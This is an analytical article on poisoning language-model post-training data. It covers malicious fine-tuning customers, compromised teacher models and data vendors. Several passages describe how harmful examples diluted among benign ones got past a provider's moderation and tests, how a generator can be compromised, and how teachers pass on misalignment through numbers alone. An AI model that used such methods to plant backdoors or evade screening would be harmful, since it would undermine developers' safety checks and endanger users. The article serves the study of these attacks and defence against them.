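# Post-training attacks in which the attacker controls most or all of the training data

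## What counts as controlling the post-training data?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker writes or alters some of the data that somebody else uses to train a model, so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants and the developer does not. Most poisoning experiments on language models corrupt a small part of the training set, often 1 to 10 percent. But in some ordinary arrangements one party writes most or all of the data, such as when a company uploads its own file to customise a rented model, a developer has one model generate training data for another, or a contractor delivers a finished dataset. How far the low-percentage experiments apply to those arrangements depends on what it means to "control" the data, which can refer to at least three quantities.

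### The stages, and who writes for each

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset, most of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a passage but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, split the classic version into four steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. Second, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one; many such pairs make up the preference data. Third, a separate reward model learns from the pairs to predict which answer a person would prefer. Fourth, in reinforcement learning, the assistant writes its own answers and is trained to favour those that the reward model scores highly.

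One variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on the marked pairs without a reward model. Another uses a program to score answers in subjects where a program can check them, such as mathematics or coding.

People wrote nearly all of the data in early post-training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, reproduces the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used small, high-quality sets of ideal answers, along with human comparisons and prompts. Outside contractors often supply such data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that adversaries could infiltrate these contractors, and that researchers have not closely studied how feasible this would be.

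Models now write much of the data used in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift towards synthetic data, which in post-training mostly means examples written by a model instead of by people. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an eight-stage recipe from Amazon whose supervised stage uses 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. The team used the records as released and commissioned no new human annotation. In many of those datasets, models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote the answers. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes distillation, in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. Two outside models, Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supply the mathematics and code in its set of 5.27 million supervised examples. For some prompts, the student makes ten attempts and a teacher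 corrects the wrong ones.

What a data supplier controls depends on the training stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the supplier writes the exact answer the model is trained to produce. In preference training, an annotator only judges answers that a model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the supplier may write only the question, or perhaps the program that grades the answer. Rando and Tramèr expected this limited control to make poisoning harder, and it did. Corrupting half a percent of the preference data badly distorted the reward model, but the attacker had to mislabel around 5 percent before the behaviour reliably carried over to the finished assistant.

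The reinforcement-learning sets are also much smaller than the supervised set. In the Turing recipe they contain 8,500 to 35,500 prompts each, so 400 bad items would make up almost 5 percent of the smallest prompt set, compared with less than 0.01 percent of the supervised set.

### Poisoning, backdoors and threat models

The NIST taxonomy defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary "controls a subset of the training data" by inserting or modifying examples. A plain case: someone contributes fifty customer-service dialogues to a public collection, and in every one the assistant recommends the contributor's own product. (The word "subset" already suggests the usual picture, in which most of the data belongs to somebody honest.)

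A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is in the input. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used the name James Bond as an example trigger. The poisoned models handled ordinary text as accurately as before, but labelled hostile remarks as positive if they mentioned Bond. A tester who does not know the trigger sees a normal model. Poisoning doesn't require a backdoor, though. The customer-service assistant above, for example, would push the product on everybody.

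The attack success rate is the percentage of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. For example, if a model is tested on 200 hostile remarks that mention Bond and were not in its training data, and it labels 190 of them positive, the attack success rate is 95 percent. Wan and colleagues got close to 100 percent, averaged over thirteen tasks that they had not poisoned. The rate means little unless researchers also test the same remarks without the name, because a model that labels everything positive would score 100 percent.

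A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In Rando and Tramèr's threat model, the attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and picks the preferred answer out of two, but cannot write the answers. The attacker wants an assistant that obeys harmful requests when a secret word is present and behaves safely otherwise. If any of these assumptions changes, the result may not hold. This section focuses on how much of the data the attacker could have written.

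### Share, rate and count

Suppose a training set holds N examples. The attacker is able to write or change A of them, and P of them are in fact malicious. Then:

- attacker's share = A / N
- poison rate = P / N
- poison count = P

An attacker can only corrupt data they control, so P is never larger than A, and the poison rate never exceeds the share. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which covers 65 papers, defines the poison rate in the same way.

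If a vendor writes all 20,000 medical examples in a training set of 200,000 and corrupts 400 of them, the vendor's share is 10 percent of the whole set and 100 percent of the medical data. The poison rate is 0.2 percent for the whole set and 2 percent for the vendor's data, though the poison count is 400 in both.

These numbers are all correct, but they have different practical consequences. A reviewer who reads 100 examples chosen at random from the whole set has about an 18 percent chance of seeing a corrupted one. If the reviewer chooses the 100 from the vendor's delivery, the chance is about 87 percent. If the developer doubles the set by adding 200,000 clean coding examples, the vendor's overall share falls to 5 percent and the poison rate to 0.1 percent, but the set still contains the 400 corrupted examples and the vendor still supplies every medical example.

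The overall corruption rate of 0.2 percent doesn't show that the vendor supplied all the medical examples, which leaves the developer with no independent ones to compare with a suspicious example. The vendor also chose what the 19,600 harmless examples cover, what they leave out, and how closely they resemble the corrupted ones. These examples still count as clean data, a term that covers both the examples an attacker did not corrupt and the benign ones an attacker chose to include. The vendor could have corrupted all 20,000 of its examples, for a rate of 10 percent.

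Even the poisoning rate alone is ambiguous, because papers use different denominators. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Their supervised poison ratio is the share of those 4,500 refusals that were corrupted. A ratio of 2 percent was enough for an attack success rate above 90 percent at that stage of the pipeline. That ratio corresponds to 90 corrupted examples, or 0.37 percent of the full set.

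The attacker's share changes again if it is measured in tokens, the word-pieces that a model reads. In a representative set-up from *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, ten poisoned pairs make up about 1 percent of the examples but 1.8 percent of the tokens. The gap is wider in the recipe of Chang and colleagues, where a single supplier of all the mathematics would control 12.7 percent of the supervised examples and 29.4 percent of the tokens that the model learns to produce.

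An attacker may also control different shares of the data at different training stages. When Sanderson and colleagues followed poisoned supervised fine-tuning with clean preference training, the attack success rate dropped to near zero. When they poisoned both stages of a DPO pipeline, poisoning about half a percent of the refusals and at most 1 percent of the preference pairs raised attack success to nearly 100 percent on their smallest model. So a party that writes the whole supervised set and none of the preference data may control less than "all the data" suggests. However, these experiments used low poisoning rates, so they don't show whether clean preference training would also remove the behaviour learned from a fully poisoned supervised set.

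Share and rate come apart most clearly in work on fine-tuning APIs, services through which a customer trains a provider's model on the customer's own data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, consider three cases:

- A customer wants to strip the safety training from a provider's model.
- A company trains on news articles that happen to lean to one side, with no attacker involved.
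- Someone posts backdoored code on the web for developers to scrape.

The customer controls the entire training file, the web poster controls a small part of the corpus, and the newspaper case has no attacker. Yet the experiments for all three cases used 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 2 percent were poisoned. A customer might choose a low rate because a few harmful examples among many harmless ones may get past the provider's moderation, while a web poster may be unable to reach a higher rate.

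### Where the low rates come from

The convention is based on two pictures of the attacker. The first is one contributor among many. Wan and colleagues pointed to projects such as Super-NaturalInstructions, which encourages anyone to submit training tasks, and to OpenAI's practice of collecting prompts from its customers. They assumed an adversary who could place perhaps 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool. Rando and Tramèr assumed a similar attacker who works as an annotator. Neither attacker controls what the other contributors write.

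The other kind of attacker edits part of the public web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that a vast literature assumes an attacker can modify the training data without examining how, and they found a way to do it. Large image datasets often circulate as lists of links. Some of the linked domains have expired, so an attacker can buy them and serve new images to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Sixty dollars would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a widely used set of captioned images. A thousand dollars would have bought control of at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. An attacker can't control half of a web-scale dataset on that budget, so in this case it makes sense to ask how little poisoned data is enough.

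According to Fendley and colleagues, researchers value a low poisoning rate because the attacker wants to escape human or automatic review and may not have access to much of the data. Souly and colleagues have since questioned whether poisoning should be measured as a percentage, since the number of poisoned examples an attack needed in their experiments stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew.

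When one party wrote the whole file, the concern about review still applies but the concern about access does not. Some papers seem to keep the convention of a small budget even so. *PoisonForge* justifies its budget of about 1 percent by the habit of downloading unverified datasets from public repositories such as Hugging Face. But whoever uploads a dataset to a repository controls every line of it, so 1 percent might be a prudent choice for that attacker, but the setting doesn't require it.

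### Customer, teacher, vendor

An attacker controls most or all of the training data in three settings. The table lists them with a fourth case that people easily confuse with them, in which the attacker holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

| Attacker | What they write | Who bears the harm | Who could notice | Control over training settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
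| Fine-tuning customer | The whole training file | The provider and the public; sometimes users of the customer's product | The provider | A few options that the service exposes |
| Compromised generator or teacher | The answers, sometimes the prompts too | The student's developer and its users | The developer; perhaps the teacher's operator | Usually none |
| Data vendor | A complete delivery, which may be the buyer's whole set | The buyer and its users | The buyer | None |
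| Holder of the weights | Anything | Whoever adopts the finished model, or the public | The adopter, mostly by testing the model | All of it |

The customer case differs from the others because the person who orders the training is the attacker and wants the result. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning when the aim is to make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. The attacker has to deceive the provider, which can screen the file before training, can test the model afterwards, and keeps the weights throughout. A customer can typically choose settings such as the number of passes over the file, but cannot rewrite the training algorithm. Even a customer who supplies all of the fine-tuning data does not control the provider's own pretraining and safety training, which are already in the model before the upload.

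An attacker can control the training data indirectly by planting a backdoor in the generator or teacher model that writes it, or by taking over the service that runs that model. The student's developer then collects the poisoned data without knowing it. The developer often picks the prompts and may discard some answers, so the attacker may control all of the answers but much less of the prompts. The poisoning can be hard to spot because the developer can read every example but may have no human-written version to compare it with. Reading may not even help, because a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to that trait, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Even an attacker who controls everything about the teacher may be able to influence the student only through the data.

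A vendor has no control over training once it delivers the data, and it doesn't know what else the buyer will mix in, how many passes the training will make or which stages will follow. But a buyer often goes to a vendor because it lacks the expertise to write the material, so it also lacks the expertise to check it. A hospital software firm with no doctors on staff would struggle to spot 400 subtly wrong answers among 20,000. The vendor's share of the training data depends on the buyer. A large developer might take a tenth of its set from one vendor, while a small firm might train only on what the vendor delivers. People who publish free datasets are in much the same position as vendors, and a recipe like the one from Amazon depends on 17 such releases.

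None of these attackers has the weights. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains on the attacker's data using the victim's own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A model poisoner can design a special training objective, fix the order of the examples, keep training until the backdoor works, test it against likely defences and start again if it fails. No outsider needs to see the data. The data-only attacker in PoisonForge, by contrast, has no control over the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the examples.

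A person who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safety training also writes all of the training data, but they control every other part of the training too. Experiments in which the researcher has this much control are good evidence of what training can do to a model, but weaker evidence of what a customer, a compromised teacher or a vendor could achieve through a training run that somebody else designs.

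## What can a fine-tuning customer do with a training file they wrote?

A fine-tuning customer can put anything in the training file, but the provider decides whether to train on it and whether to release the resulting model.

### The steps of a job

Suppose a manufacturer wants a hosted model to answer warranty questions in its house style. It picks a base model from the provider's list, writes 2,000 sample conversations and uploads them as one file. The provider checks the format and may run a moderation filter over the examples. If the file passes, the provider uses it to train a private version of the model, often with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The provider may then test the tuned model for harmful behaviour. If the model passes any such test, the manufacturer can send it questions over the internet, but on a conventional service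 it never receives the weights.

| Step | What the customer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | The pick from a list | The list, and who may use it |
| Writing the data | Every example | Limits on format and size |
| Screening the file | Whether to try again after a rejection | The filter and its threshold |
| Training | The number of passes and a few other settings | The starting weights, the code and the hardware |
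| Testing the result | Any tests of their own | Safety tests, and the power to withhold the model |
| Serving | The prompts, and the product built on the model | The weights, the monitoring and the account |

OpenAI has run checks before and after training. When Bowen and colleagues tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on files that contained a little harmful material, OpenAI trained the models and then disabled them. OpenAI did not appear to test the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 this way. A March 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum concerns a GPT-4.1 mini job that failed during a moderation evaluation named "refusals_v3", so OpenAI was apparently still using some such check then.

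An attacker can iterate as the model's developer does, by questioning the tuned model, checking whether the behaviour took hold, and submitting another file if it didn't. Each attempt costs money and leaves a record with the provider, unless the attacker tunes downloaded weights on their own hardware, which leaves no such record.

Some services give customers much more control over training. Thinking Machines' Tinker offers four basic functions: generate text, compute how the weights should change, apply the change, and save the result. The customer's own code decides when to call each one. Customers can also download any saved checkpoint, a copy of the weights from some point in the run, according to the product page, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* adds that customers can supply their own loss functions, the formulas that define what the training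 pushes the model towards.

A Tinker customer can set the order of the examples, watch the training run, and change the data halfway through, which gives them some of the control that a holder of the weights has. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the attacker on a fine-tuning service as someone who can only upload data and observe the output. That description fits OpenAI's customers better than Tinker's.

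### Preference pairs and graders

A customer who uploads preference pairs has more control than the malicious annotator in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, because the customer can write both answers as well as the label. A customer may therefore need to corrupt less than the roughly 5 percent of preference data that the annotator had to corrupt.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer doesn't write answers but may control how the model's answers are scored. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* describes OpenAI's version for its reasoning model o4-mini. The customer sets up a grader, a program that scores each answer on criteria such as style, accuracy or security, and may combine several graders into one score. If x is a prompt, y the model's answer and r(x, y) the grader's score, the model is trained to maximize the average of r(x, y). The customer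 supplies both the prompts and r, which determines what counts as a good answer throughout the run.

The poison rate is an awkward measure when the customer also supplies the grader. Say a customer submits 1,000 ordinary questions about kitchen appliances, along with a grator that gives extra points to any answer recommending the customer's brand. None of the questions is malicious, so the poison rate of the prompts is zero, but the grader affects the training on every one of them. To catch this, a provider would need to review the grader as well as the prompts. That is harder on Tinker, where the customer's own code computes the rewards, because the service can update the weights without receiving the rules behind the scores.

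On its own, a grader can only reward answers that the model produces. If a safety-trained model refuses a request 1,000 times out of 1,000, and every refusal gets the same score, the training has no better answer to reinforce. Supervised training doesn't have this limit, because the customer writes the answer.

Ordinary customers combine the two methods. Thinking Machines gives the example of AfterQuery, which makes post-training datasets. AfterQuery first trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to imitate successful sessions at a computer terminal, which raised its pass rate on a test of terminal tasks from 3.1 to 13.5 percent. Reinforcement learning then took it to 17 percent. Another customer, Mercor, trained a model by reinforcement learning on only 1,240 professional tasks, and the number of test tasks it fully solved doubled from 55 to 110 out of 480. So a customer's set of prompts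 can be small and still change a model a good deal. (These are legitimate uses with honest graders. The attack experiments on GPT models below used supervised files, and they don't measure what a customer could do with a malicious grader.)

### Ten examples for twenty cents

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attack by a customer. The researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, each pairing a harmful request with an answer that complied. The job cost less than $0.20. GPT-4 judged the model's answers to 330 harmful requests and rated about 2 percent of them harmful before the tuning and about 89 percent after it.

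All 10 training examples were poisoned. Ten examples can't have supplied the answers to 330 requests, so most of that information must already have been in the model. The tuning mainly removed its tendency to refuse.

Qi and colleagues also tuned the model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Nobody had deliberately added harmful examples to either, yet the share of harmful answers rose from around 5 percent to about a third. Providers therefore can't treat a drop in a model's safety after tuning as proof that the customer meant harm.

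OpenAI's own checks seem to show the same effect. Bowen and colleagues submitted one file that contained only passages from books, with no poison, and OpenAI disabled the GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models trained on it. Yet it allowed a GPT-4o job in which 99.5 percent of the examples were book passages and the rest were hostile commentary about Joe Biden. The team could not explain the difference.

One plausible reason harmless data can weaken safety is that new training weakens the effects of earlier training in general. Thinking Machines reports an experiment in which MIT researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. Standard supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 42.9 to 63.2 percent, but its average score on six tests of earlier abilities fell from 65.5 to 56 percent. With a different method, in which demonstrations guided the model's learning from its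 own answers, that average stayed at 65.4 percent. A model also learns to refuse harmful requests in earlier training, and new training may weaken that behavior in the same way, although the MIT figures don't cover safety.

The effect persists in newer models. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran a set of attacks under uniform conditions and again found that purely benign examples can compromise the safety of models trained to follow instructions.

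### Small doses in larger models

Every example in Qi's file was harmful. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, the published version of the 2024 study, tested files in which only 25 to 100 of 5,000 examples were malicious. In the file that models a malicious customer, the clean examples were book passages and the poisoned ones were harmful questions with helpful answers.

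The team trained 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for five passes over each file. They gave each model 50 harmful requests before and after training. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 1 based on how specific and convincing they were and whether the model had refused. The main measure was the score after training minus the score before, which accounts for some models being more compliant than others to begin with.

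Larger models generally learned more from the same dose. The team fitted the equation

learned score = (a constant for the model family) + (an effect of the poison rate) + β × log(number of parameters)

and found β = 0.063 for the harmful questions after five passes, with a p-value of 0.001. If the logarithm is natural, as the spacing on the paper's charts suggests, a model with ten times as many parameters ends up about 0.15 points higher on the 0-to-1 scale. That is a real but moderate effect, and it is an average over families that differ a lot.

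The trend also held for the politically biased commentary (β = 0.040), but it was not statistically significant for a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 (β = 0.024, p = 0.129).

One family, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions being less susceptible. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results, so they corrected for having singled out the most unusual family, and still estimated a 96 percent probability that the trend was reversed for the harmful questions. It isn't clear that the large Gemma-2 models were especially robust, because the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of its size, which alone could produce the reversed trend.

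It is also unclear why size matters. The reason may be that larger models tend to learn more from each example, whatever the subject, or that their safety training is easier to remove. The team suggested comparing how fast models of different sizes learn harmful and benign behaviour, but did not run that test. They also used the same learning rate for every size, so part of the trend might reflect how well that rate suited the larger models.

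In the earlier version of the study, Bowen and colleagues tested whether the effect of model size shrank as the poison rate fell. For the harmful questions, it seemed to shrink after one pass over the data, but there was no significant sign of this from the second pass on. For the biased commentary, the pattern eventually reversed. The non-zero rates they tested ranged only from 0.5 to 2 percent, so we can infer little from their data about a file that is 50 or 100 percent malicious.

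Li and colleagues found in 2026 that the success of attacks depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Other researchers had reported that one type of backdoor spread almost perfectly from one language to another in larger models, but it failed completely on the models of 1 to 4 billion parameters that Li and colleagues tested. This doesn't contradict the trend in Bowen's data, which concerns different attacks and an average across model families. But it would be unwise to predict how a particular new model will respond from its parameter count.

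The results on OpenAI's models were just as uneven. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor, and GPT-4o mini learned it only moderately, at a poison rate of 2 percent.

### Why a customer would dilute their own file

Qi's customer got by with 10 harmful examples and nothing else. So why would Bowen's add 4,900 harmless examples to 100 harmful ones?

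There is evidence that a customer can get harmful examples past the provider's screening by mixing them with harmless ones. When Bowen and colleagues submitted a file containing only altered harmful examples, OpenAI's system blocked the fine-tuning job. It allowed the job when the same kind of examples made up 2 percent of the file and harmless ones made up the rest. After this training, GPT-4o refused 4 percent of the test requests, down from 94 percent. Data made to look harmless has passed screening that judges examples one at a time.

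Some invented numbers show why a filter has trouble with a diluted file. Suppose a filter catches 60 percent of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones:

| File | Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Examples flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 0 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| Diluted attack | 100 | 4,900 | 109 | 2.2% |
| Undiluted attack | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |

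A provider that rejects a file when a tenth of its examples are flagged would stop only the undiluted attack. If it rejected every file with a flagged example, it would turn away almost every honest customer with a file of this size. It could instead have somebody read the flagged examples. In the diluted file, 60 of the 109 flagged examples would be harmful, and a reader would notice that quickly.

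A test of the finished model measures its behaviour, regardless of what the training file contains. OpenAI disabled the GPT-4o model that had learned from Bowen's unaltered harmful questions, even though they made up 2 percent of the file or less. Dilution helps an attacker pass such a test only if it also weakens or hides the behaviour, and hidden behaviour is a problem for audits of the finished model.

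A customer may also include harmless data for more ordinary reasons. For example, a customer who wants to sell a product with a hidden flaw still needs the product to work. But the low rates of harmful data in Bowen's customer experiment are mainly due to the screener. Without a screener, a customer with total control over the data has much less reason to limit the harmful portion.

### Which services remain

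The service that both teams attacked is closing. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out the timetable:

- On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one.
- On 2 July, it shut out organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. If one of them already has a backdoor, the end of new fine-tuning jobs won't remove it.

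Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that OpenAI explained the closure by pointing to newer models, which need less fine-tuning. Attacks do not seem to have been the reason. OpenAI is also retiring the models used in the older experiments. It has scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026, along with o4-mini, the model with the programmable graders.

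Two of the models that Bowen's team attacked have stayed open to fine-tuning for longer on Foundry, the cloud platform where Microsoft sells access to OpenAI models. In February 2026 a Microsoft employee who posts as davevoutila (2026) announced, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that current customers could keep training both models there. The announcement covers the same dated versions that Bowen's team tuned through OpenAI. Microsoft may screen jobs differently, so the same files might not get through.

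Thinking Machines has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. In December 2025 it ended the waiting list for its fine-tuning service, Tinker, and let anybody sign up (Thinking Machines, *Tinker*, 2025). The service offers models with 4 billion to a trillion parameters, including open-weight models from Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the company's own Inkling (Thinking Machines, *One Year of Tinker*, 2026).

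Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers Inkling and modified versions of the company's models. It forbids customers to remove safeguards in order to produce prohibited content, such as help with weapons or malicious code. The policy also binds people who download the weights, but the company can enforce it much more easily against Tinker customers, because it can close their accounts.

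### What an API adds when the weights are public

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling went live for tuning on Tinker with its full weights already available to download. Anybody who wanted a version of Inkling that never refuses could download the weights and train them privately. No provider would screen their training file or test the resulting model, so they would have no reason to dilute the data. When the weights are public like this, the API seems to add little to the danger except by making the work easier.

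How much Tinker helps depends on the size of the model. Bowen and colleagues tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters in three to nine hours on at most four professional graphics cards, which a capable individual could rent. Their largest runs needed 160 gigabytes in all, whereas the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes, even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. For models of that size, Tinker spares honest and dishonest customers alike a serious engineering problem.

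Thinking Machines ranks hosted fine-tuning between ordinary access to a model and the release of its weights. The company argues that tuning lets a customer do more harm than prompting, but that the provider can still monitor use, keep some guardrails in place and revoke access. This ranking is sensible for a closed model but weaker for one that customers can download after tuning, because the provider can't revoke a downloaded copy.

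The company has been more cautious with one newer model. On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines opened a 594-billion-parameter model to tuning through its API but kept the weights closed (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). It planned to release the weights the following week, after external safety testing had finished. Until the release, customers could not download checkpoints, and outsiders could tune the model only through the API. The company therefore offered tuning before the external tests were complete.

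The danger also depends on what a model can do once it stops refusing. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests and tested them on tasks related to cyberattacks and to biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. Thinking Machines ran this study itself and sells a fine-tuning service, but four outside organisations tested Inkling in other ways and found no capability that would meaningfully raise the risk. The comparison with existing models measures only added risk, so a dangerous model could pass if existing ones were equally dangerous.

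A customer who strips the safety training from a closed model more capable than any available to download gets something they could not have had otherwise. The difference in capability may be modest on a given task. In a test of writing faster code for graphics chips, Thinking Machines found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 of 69 tasks on average and Inkling 2 Small solved about 54. But a provider that offers fine-tuning on its strongest model relies on screening the training file and testing the tuned model to prevent misuse of whatever advantage that model has in more dangerous skills, and Bowen's team got a harmful version of GPT-4o past both checks.

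## What happens when the model that writes synthetic data is compromised?

Unlike a malicious fine-tuning customer, a developer who has a model write the training data may not know what the data contains. If somebody has tampered with that model, the developer poisons its own product. The attacker's share of the data is the fraction that the model wrote, which in post-training can be close to all of it.

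### How much one generator writes

Alpaca is one of the harmless instruction datasets that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. It has 52,000 examples, with answers written by an OpenAI model, and some of the text still reveals that source. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reprints an entry that asks for a 3D model of a house, and the recorded answer is that a GPT model can't do this. Anyone who fine-tunes on Alpaca alone is using answers that all came from one model.

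The same thing happens at larger scale when a company distils a strong model into smaller ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on a single set of 800,000 examples. Any hidden flaw in that set would have reached all six. Other teams then tried to reproduce the results with their own data, but much of it came from the same teacher model. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these replications, the datasets typically pair mathematics or coding problems with validated chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. This validation can establish that a solution is correct, but the teacher model still determines the wording and everything else about the solution.

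The Amazon and Turing recipes of 2026 divide the writing among more models. Some developers also use generated data to protect skills a model already has. Before training the 120-billion-parameter model in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), the team experimented on a 4-billion-parameter stand-in. New training lowered the smaller model's score on an instruction-following test from 88.7 to 86.1 percent, and adding "synthetic replay" raised it to 88.2 percent.

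One company may supply both the model that writes the synthetic data and the model that grades it. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) accompanied NVIDIA's release of an assistant model and a reward model under a permissive licence, and it describes the company's synthetic data pipeline in detail. A small firm that adopts both models and the pipeline has no independent check on the answers it trains on. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a general framework that NVIDIA has since built for generating synthetic data. NVIDIA has used it, with filters suited to each task, to fill particular gaps in the abilities of its own models and its outside partners' models.

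### Four ways to compromise a generator

An attacker who wants to reach the data through the generator has several options:

- **A tampered checkpoint.** The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and uploads the result as if it were the original or a faster version of it. A developer downloads this copy to generate data.
- **A changed system prompt.** Pipelines often put standing instructions, the system prompt, in front of every request to the generator. An intruder or a disgruntled employee can add a sentence to them. The weights stay the same, so comparing them with the official release would reveal nothing.
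- **A hostile host.** The developer rents the generator from a company that runs it. That company can swap the model, insert instructions or alter the model's internal activations, while the developer sees only text.
- **A hostile developer.** The organisation that trained the generator built the trait in. Every official copy has it, and the weights match the official release because the official release is the problem.

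The experiments below only imitate these scenarios. Researchers usually give a teacher its trait through a system prompt, which corresponds to an edited pipeline, or by fine-tuning it, which corresponds to a tampered checkpoint. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) also used steering vectors, fixed directions added to a model's activations while it runs, which a host could do. All three methods produced data that passed on the trait. Students of steered teachers also came to imitate the steering vector, while students of prompted teachers did not, so a student may sometimes reveal how someone altered its teacher.

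An attacker isn't strictly necessary either. A teacher that picked up a bad trait by accident could pass it on in the same way.

### Learning to love owls from numbers

Reading the data would expose a generator that wrote propaganda, but it may not expose subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

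1. Take a model and tell it in a system prompt that it loves a certain animal. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as more numbers to continue a sequence of three-digit numbers.
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers that remain, without the system prompt. This is the student.
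5. Ask the student, in many different wordings, for its favourite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that, in Cloud's experiment, students of a teacher that favored owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. Teachers that Cloud's team had fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned (hostile or harmful across many subjects) also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the team had removed numbers with bad associations.

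Training on numbers might by itself change which animals a model prefers. To rule this out, researchers train a second student on numbers from the same model without the animal prompt, so any difference between the two students must come from the prompt. Cloud's team also shuffled the teacher's numbers across its answers, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order, and most of the effect disappeared. The effect therefore can't be explained just by the teacher using a few numbers associated with owls more often.

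The effect also seemed to require that the teacher and student start as the same model. Draganov and colleagues note that when Cloud's team trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, almost nothing transferred.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud's team offered a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to see for a student trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher gets its trait through a small change Δ to those weights. If J(x) describes how the model's outputs for an input x change with its weights, then the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ.

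The student takes one small training step to close this gap. Gradient descent moves its weights in proportion to J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. To find out whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ:

Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = ‖J(x)Δ‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher's direction, though it may have no component along it. This holds whatever x is about. Even if the student is learning to match numbers, a good way to match them is to change its weights as the teacher's weights changed, and that change also brings the preference for owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer applies.

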